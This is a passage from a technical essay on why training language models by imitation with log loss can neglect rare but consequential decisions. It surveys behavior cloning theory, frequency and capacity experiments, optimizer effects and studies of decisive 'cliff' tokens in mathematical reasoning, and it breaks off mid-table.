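The guarantee compares the model with the demonstrator, including the demonstrator's mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how a learner can match the demonstrator's performance without the mistakes, assuming the demonstrator has a fixed probability of making one at each step. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner knows the mistake rate. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, only about one in 23,000 recordings of a 1,000-step task has no mistakes. A learner that can query the demonstrator about its own attempts avoids the exponential growth.

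For continuous actions, the guarantee can be uninformative. A driver who turns the wheel by exactly 10 degrees and a model that turns it by 10.1 never produce the same sequence of actions, so D² is at its maximum of two even though the cars follow nearly the same path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out this problem for deterministic demonstrators and instead analyzes imitation of a demonstrator with added noise.

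### A class without the demonstrator

The results so far assume that the class contains the demonstrator. When it does not, the natural goal is to come close to the best model in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues show that log loss can miss this goal by a factor that grows with sequence length.

Their simplest counterexample has three kinds of prompt and only two available models. The demonstrator answers ordinary and uncommon prompts with a string of a's, and rare prompts with a string of b's. With 100 tokens per answer and one rare prompt in 10,000, the numbers are as follows:

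| | Share of prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 97.7% | Always right | Always right |
| Uncommon prompts | 2.3% | Always right | First token wrong 20% of the time |
| Rare prompts | 0.01% | Gives each correct token a probability of 0.1 | Always right |
| Log loss per answer (nats) | | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Answers with an error | | 1 in 10,000 | 46 in 10,000 |

Log loss selects model B, which fails 46 times as often as model A. On a rare prompt, model A incurs a loss of 2.3 nats on each of the 100 tokens, for a total of 230 nats, even though the answer was already wrong after the first token. Model B's loss on an uncommon prompt is 0.22 nats. In the general construction, the ratio between the two failure rates grows in proportion to answer length. The ratio can be arbitrarily large if the models can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

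Here the model with the lower log loss, model B, handles the rarest prompts correctly at the expense of more common ones, which is the opposite of the failure in the previous section. Model B would also be the better choice if a mistake on a rare prompt did more than 46 times as much harm as a mistake on an uncommon one. So limited capacity does not always leave the rarest decisions with the most errors. A long answer to which the model assigns very low probability can add more to the loss than many small errors elsewhere, regardless of the stakes.

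Rohatgi and colleagues also describe the ρ-estimator, which avoids this problem. It compares models in pairs by the probabilities they give to entire sequences, and replaces the logarithm with a function that stays between −1 and 1. In the example, the rare prompts then count at most 0.0001 against model A, while the uncommon prompts count 0.0013 in its favor, so the method picks model A. In general, the chosen model's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is at most a constant times that of the best model, plus an error that shrinks with more data. But a neural network has too many possible weight settings for this search to be practical.

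### Reweighting the steps

In this example, multiplying the loss on uncommon prompts by five would help, because it would raise model B's total to 0.026 nats, just above model A's. But the developer would have to know which prompts to weight, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that fits one step at a time works in every case.

The theorem covers any learner that chooses its rule for each position using only the demonstrator's behavior up to that position and the rules it has already chosen. In the proof, the demonstrator always writes the same secret string of H zeros and ones. At each position, the learner must guess the whole string, and the guess must be right up to that position. Each different guess makes the learner fail on one of the 2^H possible prompts. A learner that knew the string would use one guess throughout and fail on one prompt, but a learner that sees one digit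 at a time guesses the next digit wrong about half the time, so it uses about H/2 different guesses and fails on about H/2 prompts.

The theorem applies to any loss that sums a separate term for each position, provided that each position has its own parameters. Weighting these terms by the position, the context so far or the action just taken does not remove the barrier, because the learner in the theorem may already use all three.

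The value of paying an invoice depends on what happens afterwards, including the demonstrator's later choices, which the learner in the theorem cannot use. A weight computed from those choices, or from whether the complete recording ended in success, therefore appears to fall outside the theorem. The proof does not rule out such weights, though they may not work.

The theorem has two further limits. Language models use the same parameters at every position, so what they learn at one position affects the others. The best model in the construction also fails on only one prompt in 2^H, so with 100 tokens, even fifty times that failure rate is far too small to notice. The earlier counterexample, where 46 answers per 10,000 fail, is more worrying in practice, but it applies to plain log loss and not to every weighted version.

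### Does the distance matter?

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the growth with length is an artifact of measuring a model's error by Hellinger distance. When error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole sequences, training with log loss gives a model whose error is within a constant factor of the best available model's, at any length. The error from having too little data still grows in proportion to the length.

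The theorem is correct, but it measures success by divergence, which log loss already minimizes. Model B does better than model A by that measure, at 0.005 nats compared with 0.023, yet it gives more wrong answers. A small divergence still limits the shortfall in payoff to at most R times the square root of half the divergence, where R is the payoff range. For model B that limit is about 5% of the range, and its actual failure rate is 0.46%.

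The distance between two models can also exaggerate the problem. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, compared the language model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller model trained to imitate it. They used total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. On questions from the AIME mathematics competition, answer lengths alone showed that this distance was at least 30%. Yet the smaller model's accuracy was only 5.5 percentage points lower, so much of the difference between the models did not affect whether an answer was correct.

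When a model cannot match an expert exactly, whether this does harm depends on which parts of the expert's behavior it has to give up. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an expert's darts scatter around the point (−2, 2), and every dart that lands above the horizontal axis scores. One learner can aim only at points on the vertical axis. It imitates the expert best by aiming at (0, 2), which is the same height, so it scores 97.7% of the time, as the expert does. Another learner can aim only along the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal. It imitates the expert best by aiming at the origin, where it scores half the time, although it could score almost always by aiming further up the diagonal. Zhang and colleagues fitted the learners by reverse KL divergence, described below, but log loss gives the same result here.

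They also found in their training experiments that imitation from recordings matched the demonstrator on arithmetic puzzles and school mathematics when the demonstrator was a version of the learner's own base model trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation fell well short when the learner could not represent the demonstrator. Their theory offers an explanation that applies even to a single decision. A strong expert may solve every problem, but only one in C of its solutions may use a method simple enough for the learner to reproduce. In the worst case, the learner then needs about C times as many recordings. In Christiano's block-stacking example, C is infinite because the human never stacks slowly.

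Reverse KL divergence averages over the model's own behavior instead of the demonstrator's, so it does not penalize a limited model for leaving out some of what the demonstrator does. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) proves guarantees for this approach when the model class does not contain the demonstrator. The learner needs to know the probabilities behind the demonstrator's choices, which are available from another language model but not from a human. Reverse KL would not help Christiano's robot either, because any chance of slow stacking would make the divergence infinite.

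### Low stakes and high stakes

All these bounds concern expected payoff, which is enough only if a few bad decisions can do little harm before retraining. Christiano gives this low-stakes condition a formal version in his 2021 post *low stakes alignment*. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change expected utility, k the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a given decision, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total utility to come within a constant multiple of

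$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

of the utility that a system with the right aims would achieve. The gap per decision then shrinks as T grows. But Christiano notes that the bound means something only if ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If a clumsy reply costs one cent and retraining takes effect after 1,000 decisions, ρk is ten euros. For payments of 20,000 euros it is 20 million.

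Christiano's argument assumes training on an objective that measures utility, and he says it is reasonable to expect the argument to hold for neural networks but does not prove it. Under plain log loss, a model with no spare capacity could keep making the same rare mistake even after retraining. Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano warns that things could still deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that people do not understand.

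In a high-stakes setting, a single failure can ruin a firm. If one fraudulent payment would bankrupt it, its model pays every fraudster, and each thread has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fraudulent, the chance of bankruptcy within 10,000 threads is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) models this case. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step, and the learner should do nearly as well as a mentor over the whole period. The total added risk has to approach zero even as the number of steps grows, so a low average error rate is not enough. To keep that risk below 1% over a million threads, the firm could tolerate a fatal mistake in at most about one thread per hundred million. By the earlier arithmetic, with a complexity of 1,000, it would take about 100 billion recordings to rule out the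 possibility that the model always gets some decision of that frequency wrong. The learner in the paper can also ask the mentor what to do, so it does not have to rely on recordings alone.

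## Experiments on frequency and limited capacity

If a model's capacity goes to whatever lowers the average loss most, a small model should learn nothing about some rare things, however often it sees them. Gu and colleagues tested this by mixing biographies of invented people into ordinary web text.

### Invented people in web text

Each invented person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Gu and colleagues picked these at random, so a model could learn them only from the biographies. The rest of the training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The researchers trained models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested them with prompts such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". They counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

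The table gives results for a model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies. Every run lasted 32 billion tokens except the one in the last row, which was 16 times as long.

| Biographies' share of the text | Times the model read each biography (approximate) | Details recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
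| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |
| 20%, longer run | 3,000 | Near zero |

Random guessing gives 0.44%, so the model had learned nothing at a share of 20%. A lack of examples can't explain this, because the model read each biography 3,000 times at that share, while at 40% about 400 readings were enough for it to learn two-fifths of the details.

A lack of storage can't explain it either. Recording one person's details takes about 45 bits, so all the biographies take about 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models stored about two bits per parameter, which would give this model a capacity of 140 million bits. The model had room for every biography, but according to the knapsack argument, it lowered its average loss more by using that room for web text.

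Even at these large shares, each biography comes up rarely, about once in 130 million tokens at a share of 25% and about once in 70 million at 45%. The bank-account decision in the earlier example was much more common, at once per million tokens. However, recognizing a fraud probably takes far more than 45 bits, so the thresholds for biographies are a poor guide to the thresholds for decisions.

Larger models can learn rarer facts. Gu and colleagues varied how often each of 10,000 people appeared in the training data and found the frequency below which each model's recall fell under 80%. By their fitted curve, a model ten times as large can learn people who appear about 14 times less often, compared with the factor of about 19 that their theory predicted. They also tested finished models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on facts from Wikidata, using Wikipedia page views as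 a rough measure of how often each fact appears in training text. The larger models in each family could generally recall facts about less popular subjects.

The threshold also appeared when the models had to learn a procedure, which matters here because a decision is more like a skill than a fact. Gu and colleagues removed every document containing the word "slope" from a collection of mathematical web pages and added worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Accuracy again jumped once the share of mathematical text or the size of the model passed a certain value. One model solved 60% of new problems after seeing fewer than 5% of all possible problems, so it had learned a method.

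The evidence is strongest for small models. Gu and colleagues repeated the 32-billion-token runs in the table with three random seeds, but could not repeat every experiment. Their runs with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters covered only one or two billion tokens. They also expect the jumps to be less visible in real text collections, where some facts are harder to learn than others.

### Raising the frequency of each fact

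Gu and colleagues tried two remedies that make each fact more frequent without giving the biographies a larger share of the training text. One is to discard some of the biographies. A model with 410 million parameters recalled 0.4% of the details of 1.28 million people when their biographies made up 20% of its training text. When Gu and colleagues kept a quarter of the people and repeated their biographies more often to fill the same share, the model recalled 23.5% of the details. Keeping 56% raised recall to 39.8%, but at 62.5% each person was again too rare and recall fell to 1.2%. The model's average score on five general tests was about one percentage point lower than that of a model trained on web text alone.

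The other remedy is to state facts more briefly. Gu and colleagues supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with short entries that contained only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these entries amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned twenty times as many.

Neither method selects facts by importance. Gu and colleagues chose at random which half of the people to leave out of the training data, and a model can't learn anything about the people left out. A developer who wanted a model to handle fraud well would have to deliberately keep the fraud cases and discard something else.

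### How small models lose what they learn

The knapsack argument describes the best possible use of limited capacity, but not how training reaches it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found that small models learn from rare examples but then lose what they learned.

They trained OLMo models, another open family, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text with examples of new tasks inserted. In one task, the model had to compare the ranks of two tokens in a hidden ranking of 100 arbitrary tokens. The examples ranged in frequency from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, and they could also compare pairs they had never seen.

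In another experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed and changed only their spacing. A model might see one example in every batch, or 100 examples together in every hundredth batch. Wider gaps led to higher loss on the task. A small model improved briefly after each group of examples, but updates from ordinary text undid the improvement before the next group arrived. A large model had already learned most of what it could from ordinary text, so those updates were weaker and left the rare skill in place.

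Huang and colleagues also studied a simpler system, in which a network learns a mixture of regression tasks. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature reduces the loss on that task. The network could have learned any of the tasks alone, so "limited capacity" in these experiments means that a model can't learn a task alongside everything else in its data. Developers can sometimes teach a model such a task through later training, and Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of a task may be cheaper than building a larger model.

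### Skills in order of use

The idea that frequency determines the order of learning is older than these experiments. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's abilities consist of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and training adds the most useful ones first. Suppose the k-th most common quantum is needed with frequency

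$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount when it is needed, the loss remaining after a model learns the first n quanta is proportional to n^−α. Many sudden gains then add up to the smooth decline in average loss that developers see as models grow.

To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles. Each puzzle asked whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. With α at 0.4, the hundredth most common puzzle came up about 630 times less often than the most common one. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one suddenly, although the average loss fell smoothly.

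The results were less clear-cut for real language. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that the loss on most individual tokens fell in several steps as model size increased, as if several skills contributed to each prediction. A model may therefore improve gradually at a rare decision as it learns the skills that decision requires.

Later work has qualified the model's account of the order in which skills are learned. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes it for treating skills as independent, when some build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) questions the assumption that a skill half as common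 takes twice as long to learn, arguing that this holds only for plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest method of adjusting a network's parameters.

### Rare words and the optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns the slope of the loss, called the gradient, into a change in the parameters. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a rare word has little influence. Most developers use other optimizers. Adam, for many years the usual choice for language models, rescales each parameter's change by the recent size of its gradients, so parameters with small gradients get relatively larger steps.

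In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles and sorted the tokens it had to predict into ten groups by frequency. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten. They got a similar result with images of digits. Half the images came from ten common classes and half from about 10,000 classes with five images each, and gradient descent learned almost nothing about the rare half.

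For a simplified problem, Kunstner and colleagues proved that under gradient descent the loss on a class with frequency π falls in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\pi t}$$

where t is training time. A class a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam that uses only the direction of each gradient, the speed does not depend on frequency.

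A newer optimizer called Muon reduces the gap further. It works on whole matrices of parameters and makes the update equally strong in all the directions the gradient contains. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million parameters on more than 200,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared far more often than others. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often. On the rarest, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did substantially better than Adam.

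So part of the trouble with rare tokens comes from the optimizer rather than log loss itself. But a better optimizer can't increase a network's capacity. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, and their networks still learned the common puzzles first. Huang and colleagues also used Adam for their regression tasks, and training the networks up to ten times longer did not lower the loss further.

Rare words are also different from rare decisions. "Telephone" and "pay" are common words, but the bank-account decision is rare because the situation in which one of them has to come next is rare. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that Adam may also help with rare rules inside a network, but their experiments measure the frequency of the token the model has to predict.

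### Likely answers to exact questions

Frequency can affect a model's answers even when a question has only one correct answer. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer was likely text. A good test is to decode a message in which every letter has been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet, because the method is the same for any message. According to the summary in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

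OpenAI then released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests on o1 and found that it, too, was more accurate when the answer was likely. o1 also used more tokens on problems with unlikely answers.

An office assistant with this weakness might get an unusual instruction wrong even when it is clear. If told to pay a familiar supplier everything except the last cent, for example, it might pay the full amount because that is what usually happens. GPT-4 and o1 are old models, though, and the gap may be much smaller in their successors. The tests also measure something different from the biography experiments, since a model can know a method well and still err toward a likely answer when applying it.

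### Networks that fit everything

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting examples had almost no lasting effect in networks large enough to fit all their training data. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and made one animal count up to 256 times as much as the other in the loss. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relation between the weights and the share of images that a network classified as dogs. Networks trained with different example weights agreed on 82% of the test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

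This happens because a network that classifies every training example correctly no longer has to trade one error against another. It can keep lowering its log loss by becoming more confident about every example. In simple networks, the boundary between the classes then comes to depend on where the examples lie, not on their weights in the loss. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a theoretical account of the finding.

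This result implies that if a network can fit all its training examples, rare cases no longer lose out to common ones in the way the capacity argument describes, but giving the rare cases more weight won't help either. Having few distinct examples still did harm. When Byrd and Lipton removed many of the pictures of one animal, the network became biased toward the other, and weighting the remaining pictures more heavily did not correct the bias.

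The weights do matter during training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits apart after 40 steps but needed 183 for the rare ones. With the weighted loss, it could distinguish all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both methods end at the same solution, so the weights change only how soon the network learns the rare classes.

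Language models in pretraining are mostly still at the stage where weights matter. They train on most of their text only once, so they have little chance to memorize how each email ended. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) compared a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model's loss on documents from its training data with its loss on similar documents it had not seen. The losses were almost the same, so the model had not fitted the individual documents it was trained on. The 70-million-parameter model in Gu and colleagues' long run was even further from fitting everything, since it had learned nothing from biographies it had trained on thousands of times.

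Repeating the training text brings a model closer to the situation Byrd and Lipton studied. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that more passes steadily lowered the loss on the training text but eventually raised it on new text, a sign of memorization. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested weight decay, which discourages large parameters. Weight decay did not help ordinary language models trained for one pass over 96 billion tokens, but omitting it severely harmed those trained for 96 passes over one billion. This matters because Byrd and Lipton found that a similar penalty restored some of the effect of example weights. Neither 2025 study varied example weights, so they support the distinction between one pass and many only indirectly.

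Later training on a small set of demonstrations is a closer match, because developers often go through the set several times. Even there, the number of passes is usually low. Byrd and Lipton tested BERT, an early language model, on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually trained it for three or four passes, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Larger models may reach that point sooner, as *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites a finding that weights affect large models less than small ones.

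### Frequency without stakes

The facts in these experiments, such as where Gracie Tessa Howell was born, are inconsequential, and so are the inserted tasks and puzzles. This lets the researchers change how often something appears and leave everything else alone. The experiments are therefore good evidence that frequency and limited capacity together can stop a model from learning something it could otherwise have learned, but they don't show how often consequential decisions occur in real text or in recordings of people at work.

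Random facts are also close to the worst case, because a model can't learn any part of them from other text, whereas it can learn the skills behind a decision about a suspicious payment that way. Whether consequential decisions fall below a model's threshold depends on how they are spread through real data and how much of the required skill the model has already learned from other text.

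## Where language models' loss sits and which tokens decide the outcome

In real text, the harm done by log loss depends on whether the tokens that models predict badly are also the ones that determine success. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on individual tokens during training. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model already trained on general text, on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they saved a copy of the model and measured its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens.

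| Loss during the run | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| Fell from high to low | 26% |
| High throughout | 11% |
| Rose from low to high | 12% |

Most of the improvement in loss came from only about a quarter of the tokens, and loss rose on nearly half as many. Loss on many tokens in the low-loss and high-loss groups also fluctuated between checkpoints. A model's average loss can therefore fall steadily while its predictions of some tokens get worse.

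### Loss that more learning can remove

Even a perfect model has some loss when the writer's choice is unpredictable, such as between "Kind regards" and "Best regards". More training can remove only the loss above that minimum.

Lin and colleagues think that the 11% of tokens with persistently high loss are probably unpredictable. That is plausible for noisy web text, but a run with one small model can't confirm it. Larger models learn rarer facts and skills, as the biography experiments showed, so some tokens that stayed hard for TinyLlama might be easy for a model a hundred times its size.

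Comparing two models on the same tokens helps separate the two kinds of loss. If one model has an average loss of 1.5 nats on a kind of token and a better model has an average loss of 0.2, at least 1.3 nats of the first model's loss is removable. Lin and colleagues used this kind of comparison to choose which tokens to train on, which greatly improved their models' scores on mathematics tests.

### Uncertainty in a model's own reasoning

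Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy rather than loss, using text that a model had written itself. They gave Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model that reasons at length before answering, problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and collected over a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 at about 51% of the tokens and above 0.672 at 20%. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so at the most uncertain fifth of tokens the model was at least about as uncertain as someone predicting a coin toss.

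That fifth contributed at least 0.134 nats to the average entropy per token, while the half with the lowest entropy contributed at most 0.005. When a model samples its own text, its expected loss at each position equals its entropy there, so its loss is concentrated in the same way. None of that loss is error, because the model isn't reproducing anyone else's text.

The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly words that connect steps of reasoning or introduce an assumption, such as "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because the reasoning can go in several directions from there.

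They tested this idea by changing the temperature, a setting that evens out or sharpens a model's probabilities. At a temperature of two, odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1. Raising the temperature only at forking tokens gave much better scores than raising it only at the other tokens, where it could turn the output into nonsense. Lowering it did more harm at forking tokens than at the others.

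Wang and colleagues conclude that a model benefits from variety at its forks. Errors at other tokens are just as relevant to log loss. A wrong symbol in the middle of a formula can ruin an answer, so the gap between the best and worst available tokens is large there. These tokens still add almost no loss, because the model almost never chooses badly.

### Finding the tokens that change the outcome

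Wang and colleagues then trained models on forking tokens alone, with good results, but entropy doesn't measure how much the outcome depends on a choice. Researchers estimate that with rollouts. They cut off a model's response just before a token, let the model finish it many times, and count the correct answers. Then they do the same with the token included. If 45 of 64 rollouts succeed without the token and 20 of 64 with it, the estimated success rate drops from 70% to 31%. With a reward of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, the success rate is the value of the context, assuming the model makes all the later choices.

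Microsoft's Phi-4 report used this method to find pivotal tokens, where the success rate changes by at least 20 percentage points. It found them by dividing responses into smaller and smaller pieces. *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin et al., 2024) defined a critical token as one after which the estimated success rate is zero and stays below 5% for the rest of the response.

By that point the damage may already have been done. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, therefore look for the token at which the success rate falls sharply, even if it remains above zero. They count a token as a cliff token if the drop is larger than

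$$0.1+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two estimated rates. With 64 rollouts on each side, the required drop ranges from 0.18 to 0.24, depending on the rates.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to factor 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a second 7 instead of the 3. Until then it could still have solved the problem, but most rollouts that continued from that digit gave a wrong answer.

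Ko and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used 230 problems: 100 school mathematics problems from GSM1K, 100 harder ones from MATH500, and all 30 from the 2025 AIME. Each model answered each problem once, and the researchers ran 64 rollouts at nearly every position in the response, stopping early only when the response seemed beyond recovery. This took about 4,000 GPU hours.

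They found 709 cliff tokens, in 358 of the 1,610 responses. The number depends heavily on the threshold. Replacing 0.1 with 0.4 in the formula leaves only 80. Of the responses that contained a cliff token, 32% still ended with the correct answer. In one of these, Qwen3-4B's success rate fell to 16% after two cliff tokens, neither of which was the model's arithmetic mistake. The rate rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to check its arithmetic.

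To test whether cliff tokens cause failures, Ko and colleagues took wrong responses and ran new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the success rate was 0.60 without the cliff token and 0.23 with it. This sample had only 21 responses, but the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is still 23 percentage points. On MATH500, the same model scored 0.54 without the token and 0.27 with it. In 18 of 19 comparisons, restarting just before the first cliff token also restored more correct answers than restarting just before the critical token.

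### Cliffs where the model was almost certain

Ko and colleagues sort cliff tokens into three types by the probabilities the model assigned. At a deterministic cliff, the model gave the token a probability of more than 0.99. At an uncertain cliff, the token was the most likely one, but others had a real chance. At a sampled-off cliff, random sampling picked a less likely token. The table shows how often each model's cliffs were deterministic and how often they were sampled-off.

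| Model | Almost certain, all tokens | Almost certain, cliff tokens | Unlucky draws, cliff tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 48% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 44% | 19% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64% | 30% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 22% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 17% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74% | 9% | 62% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 45% | 21% |

Between 9% and 48% of cliff tokens were near-certain choices, and the share rose with model size in both the Qwen3 and Llama families. Ko and colleagues infer that, as models grow, their errors shift from unlucky draws to confident choices. That would be a problem for any method that uses loss to find important tokens, because a near-certain token has almost no loss.

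The arithmetic of rollouts gives a different explanation. A model's success rate before a token is the average of its success rates after every possible next token, weighted by their probabilities:

$$V(x)=\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,V(x,a)$$

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, all the other tokens together have only 0.01 of the weight in this average. Writing that token can therefore lower the success rate by at most 0.01. A drop had to be at least 0.18 to count as a cliff, so at cliffs where the model was nearly certain of the token, almost all of the measured drop must come from chance differences between two sets of 64 rollouts.

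Drops of this size can easily arise by chance. Where the true success rate is 50%, two sets of 64 rollouts will differ enough to produce a false cliff about once in 300 tokens, and a response can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. If chance drops are equally common at certain and uncertain tokens, they account for about 69% of the cliff tokens in Qwen3-8B, 33% in Llama-3.1-8B and 12% in Llama-3.2-1B. Each figure is the share of near-certain tokens among cliff tokens, divided by their share among all tokens. Confident errors may then appear to rise in larger models only because those models have fewer real cliffs.

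Two other results from Ko and colleagues fit this explanation. In wrong answers to MATH500 problems, Qwen3-8B's first cliff tokens had each qualified with a drop of at least 18 points, but the average drop in new rollouts was about 12 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 27 points. When the researchers compared success rates only every four tokens, they found just 41% of the cliff tokens. They attribute this to quick recoveries within the four tokens, but chance drops would disappear in the same way. By this estimate, most of the cliffs in the Llama models are still real, and the recovery result still holds.

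The same equation implies that a token can lower the success rate by 0.37 only if the model gave it a probability of at most 0.63, which is a loss of at least 0.46 nats. So part of the overlap between uncertain tokens and decisive ones comes from how researchers define a decisive token. The method also can't detect a mistake the model is certain to make. A model that pays every fraudster has a success rate of zero before and after it writes "pay", so that decision would never count as a cliff, even though it costs 20,000 euros.

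Ko and colleagues describe a related limit. In all 30 of Llama-3.2-1B's wrong answers to the AIME problems, the success rate stayed below 5% from start to finish, so no token could have caused a large drop.

### Trying the alternatives

To measure the stakes of a decision directly, researchers have to make the model take each option in turn. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this at 500 points in the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, almost all among the most uncertain 5% of positions. They chose problems of medium difficulty, which the model solved in two to six of eight attempts. At each point, they tried every token the model gave a probability of at least 0.01 and ran 128 rollouts for each.

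The success rates of the best and worst options differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by no more than 14.1 points in nine cases out of ten. Even these figures are too high, because noise in the estimates widens the gap between the highest and lowest. With 128 rollouts each, five equally good tokens with a success rate of 50% would show a gap of about ten points by chance. Yang and colleagues showed that the differences among tokens are larger overall than chance can explain, so some of them are real. Still, the choice of token at a typical fork in this model's reasoning has little effect on its success rate.

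At these positions, a more probable token was also no more likely to be a better one. Yang and colleagues took pairs of options whose success rates differed by at least eight points and tested how well the model's probabilities ranked them. The probabilities scored 50.9, where guessing scores 50, and 54.9 at somewhat less uncertain positions.

A simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity scored slightly higher, at 58.7. When Yang and colleagues used a readout of this kind to choose the token at up to 64 uncertain positions, the success rate rose from 50.2% to 54.5%. Always taking the most probable token gave 50.6%. A good rule for making many such choices can therefore have a noticeable effect, even though each choice may matter little.

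In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) also tried alternative tokens where the model was confident. They took correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, replaced one token at a time with the model's second choice, and let the model finish by always taking its most probable token. They counted the original token as decisive if the answer became wrong.

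The researchers then ranked the tokens in 500 solutions by several scores to see which put the decisive tokens near the top. Ranking by entropy found fewer of them than ranking by how much masking a token changes the model's predicted answer. The test is rough because it uses a single continuation after each substitution, and another attempt might have recovered. But unlike ordinary rollouts, it can detect high stakes at tokens the model predicts confidently, and entropy was a poor guide there too.

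### Training on cliff tokens alone

If a few tokens decide whether a response succeeds, training on those tokens alone should improve a model. Ko and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. The method usually compares whole responses, but they used it to compare single tokens, with the cliff token as the rejected choice and tokens that kept the success rate up as the preferred ones.

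They searched for cliffs in the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, and ran 64 rollouts for each of the ten most probable tokens at every cliff. They then trained three models separately on each type of cliff. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems that the models solved.

| Model | Before training | Near-certain cliffs | Uncertain cliffs | Unlucky draws | Whole responses |
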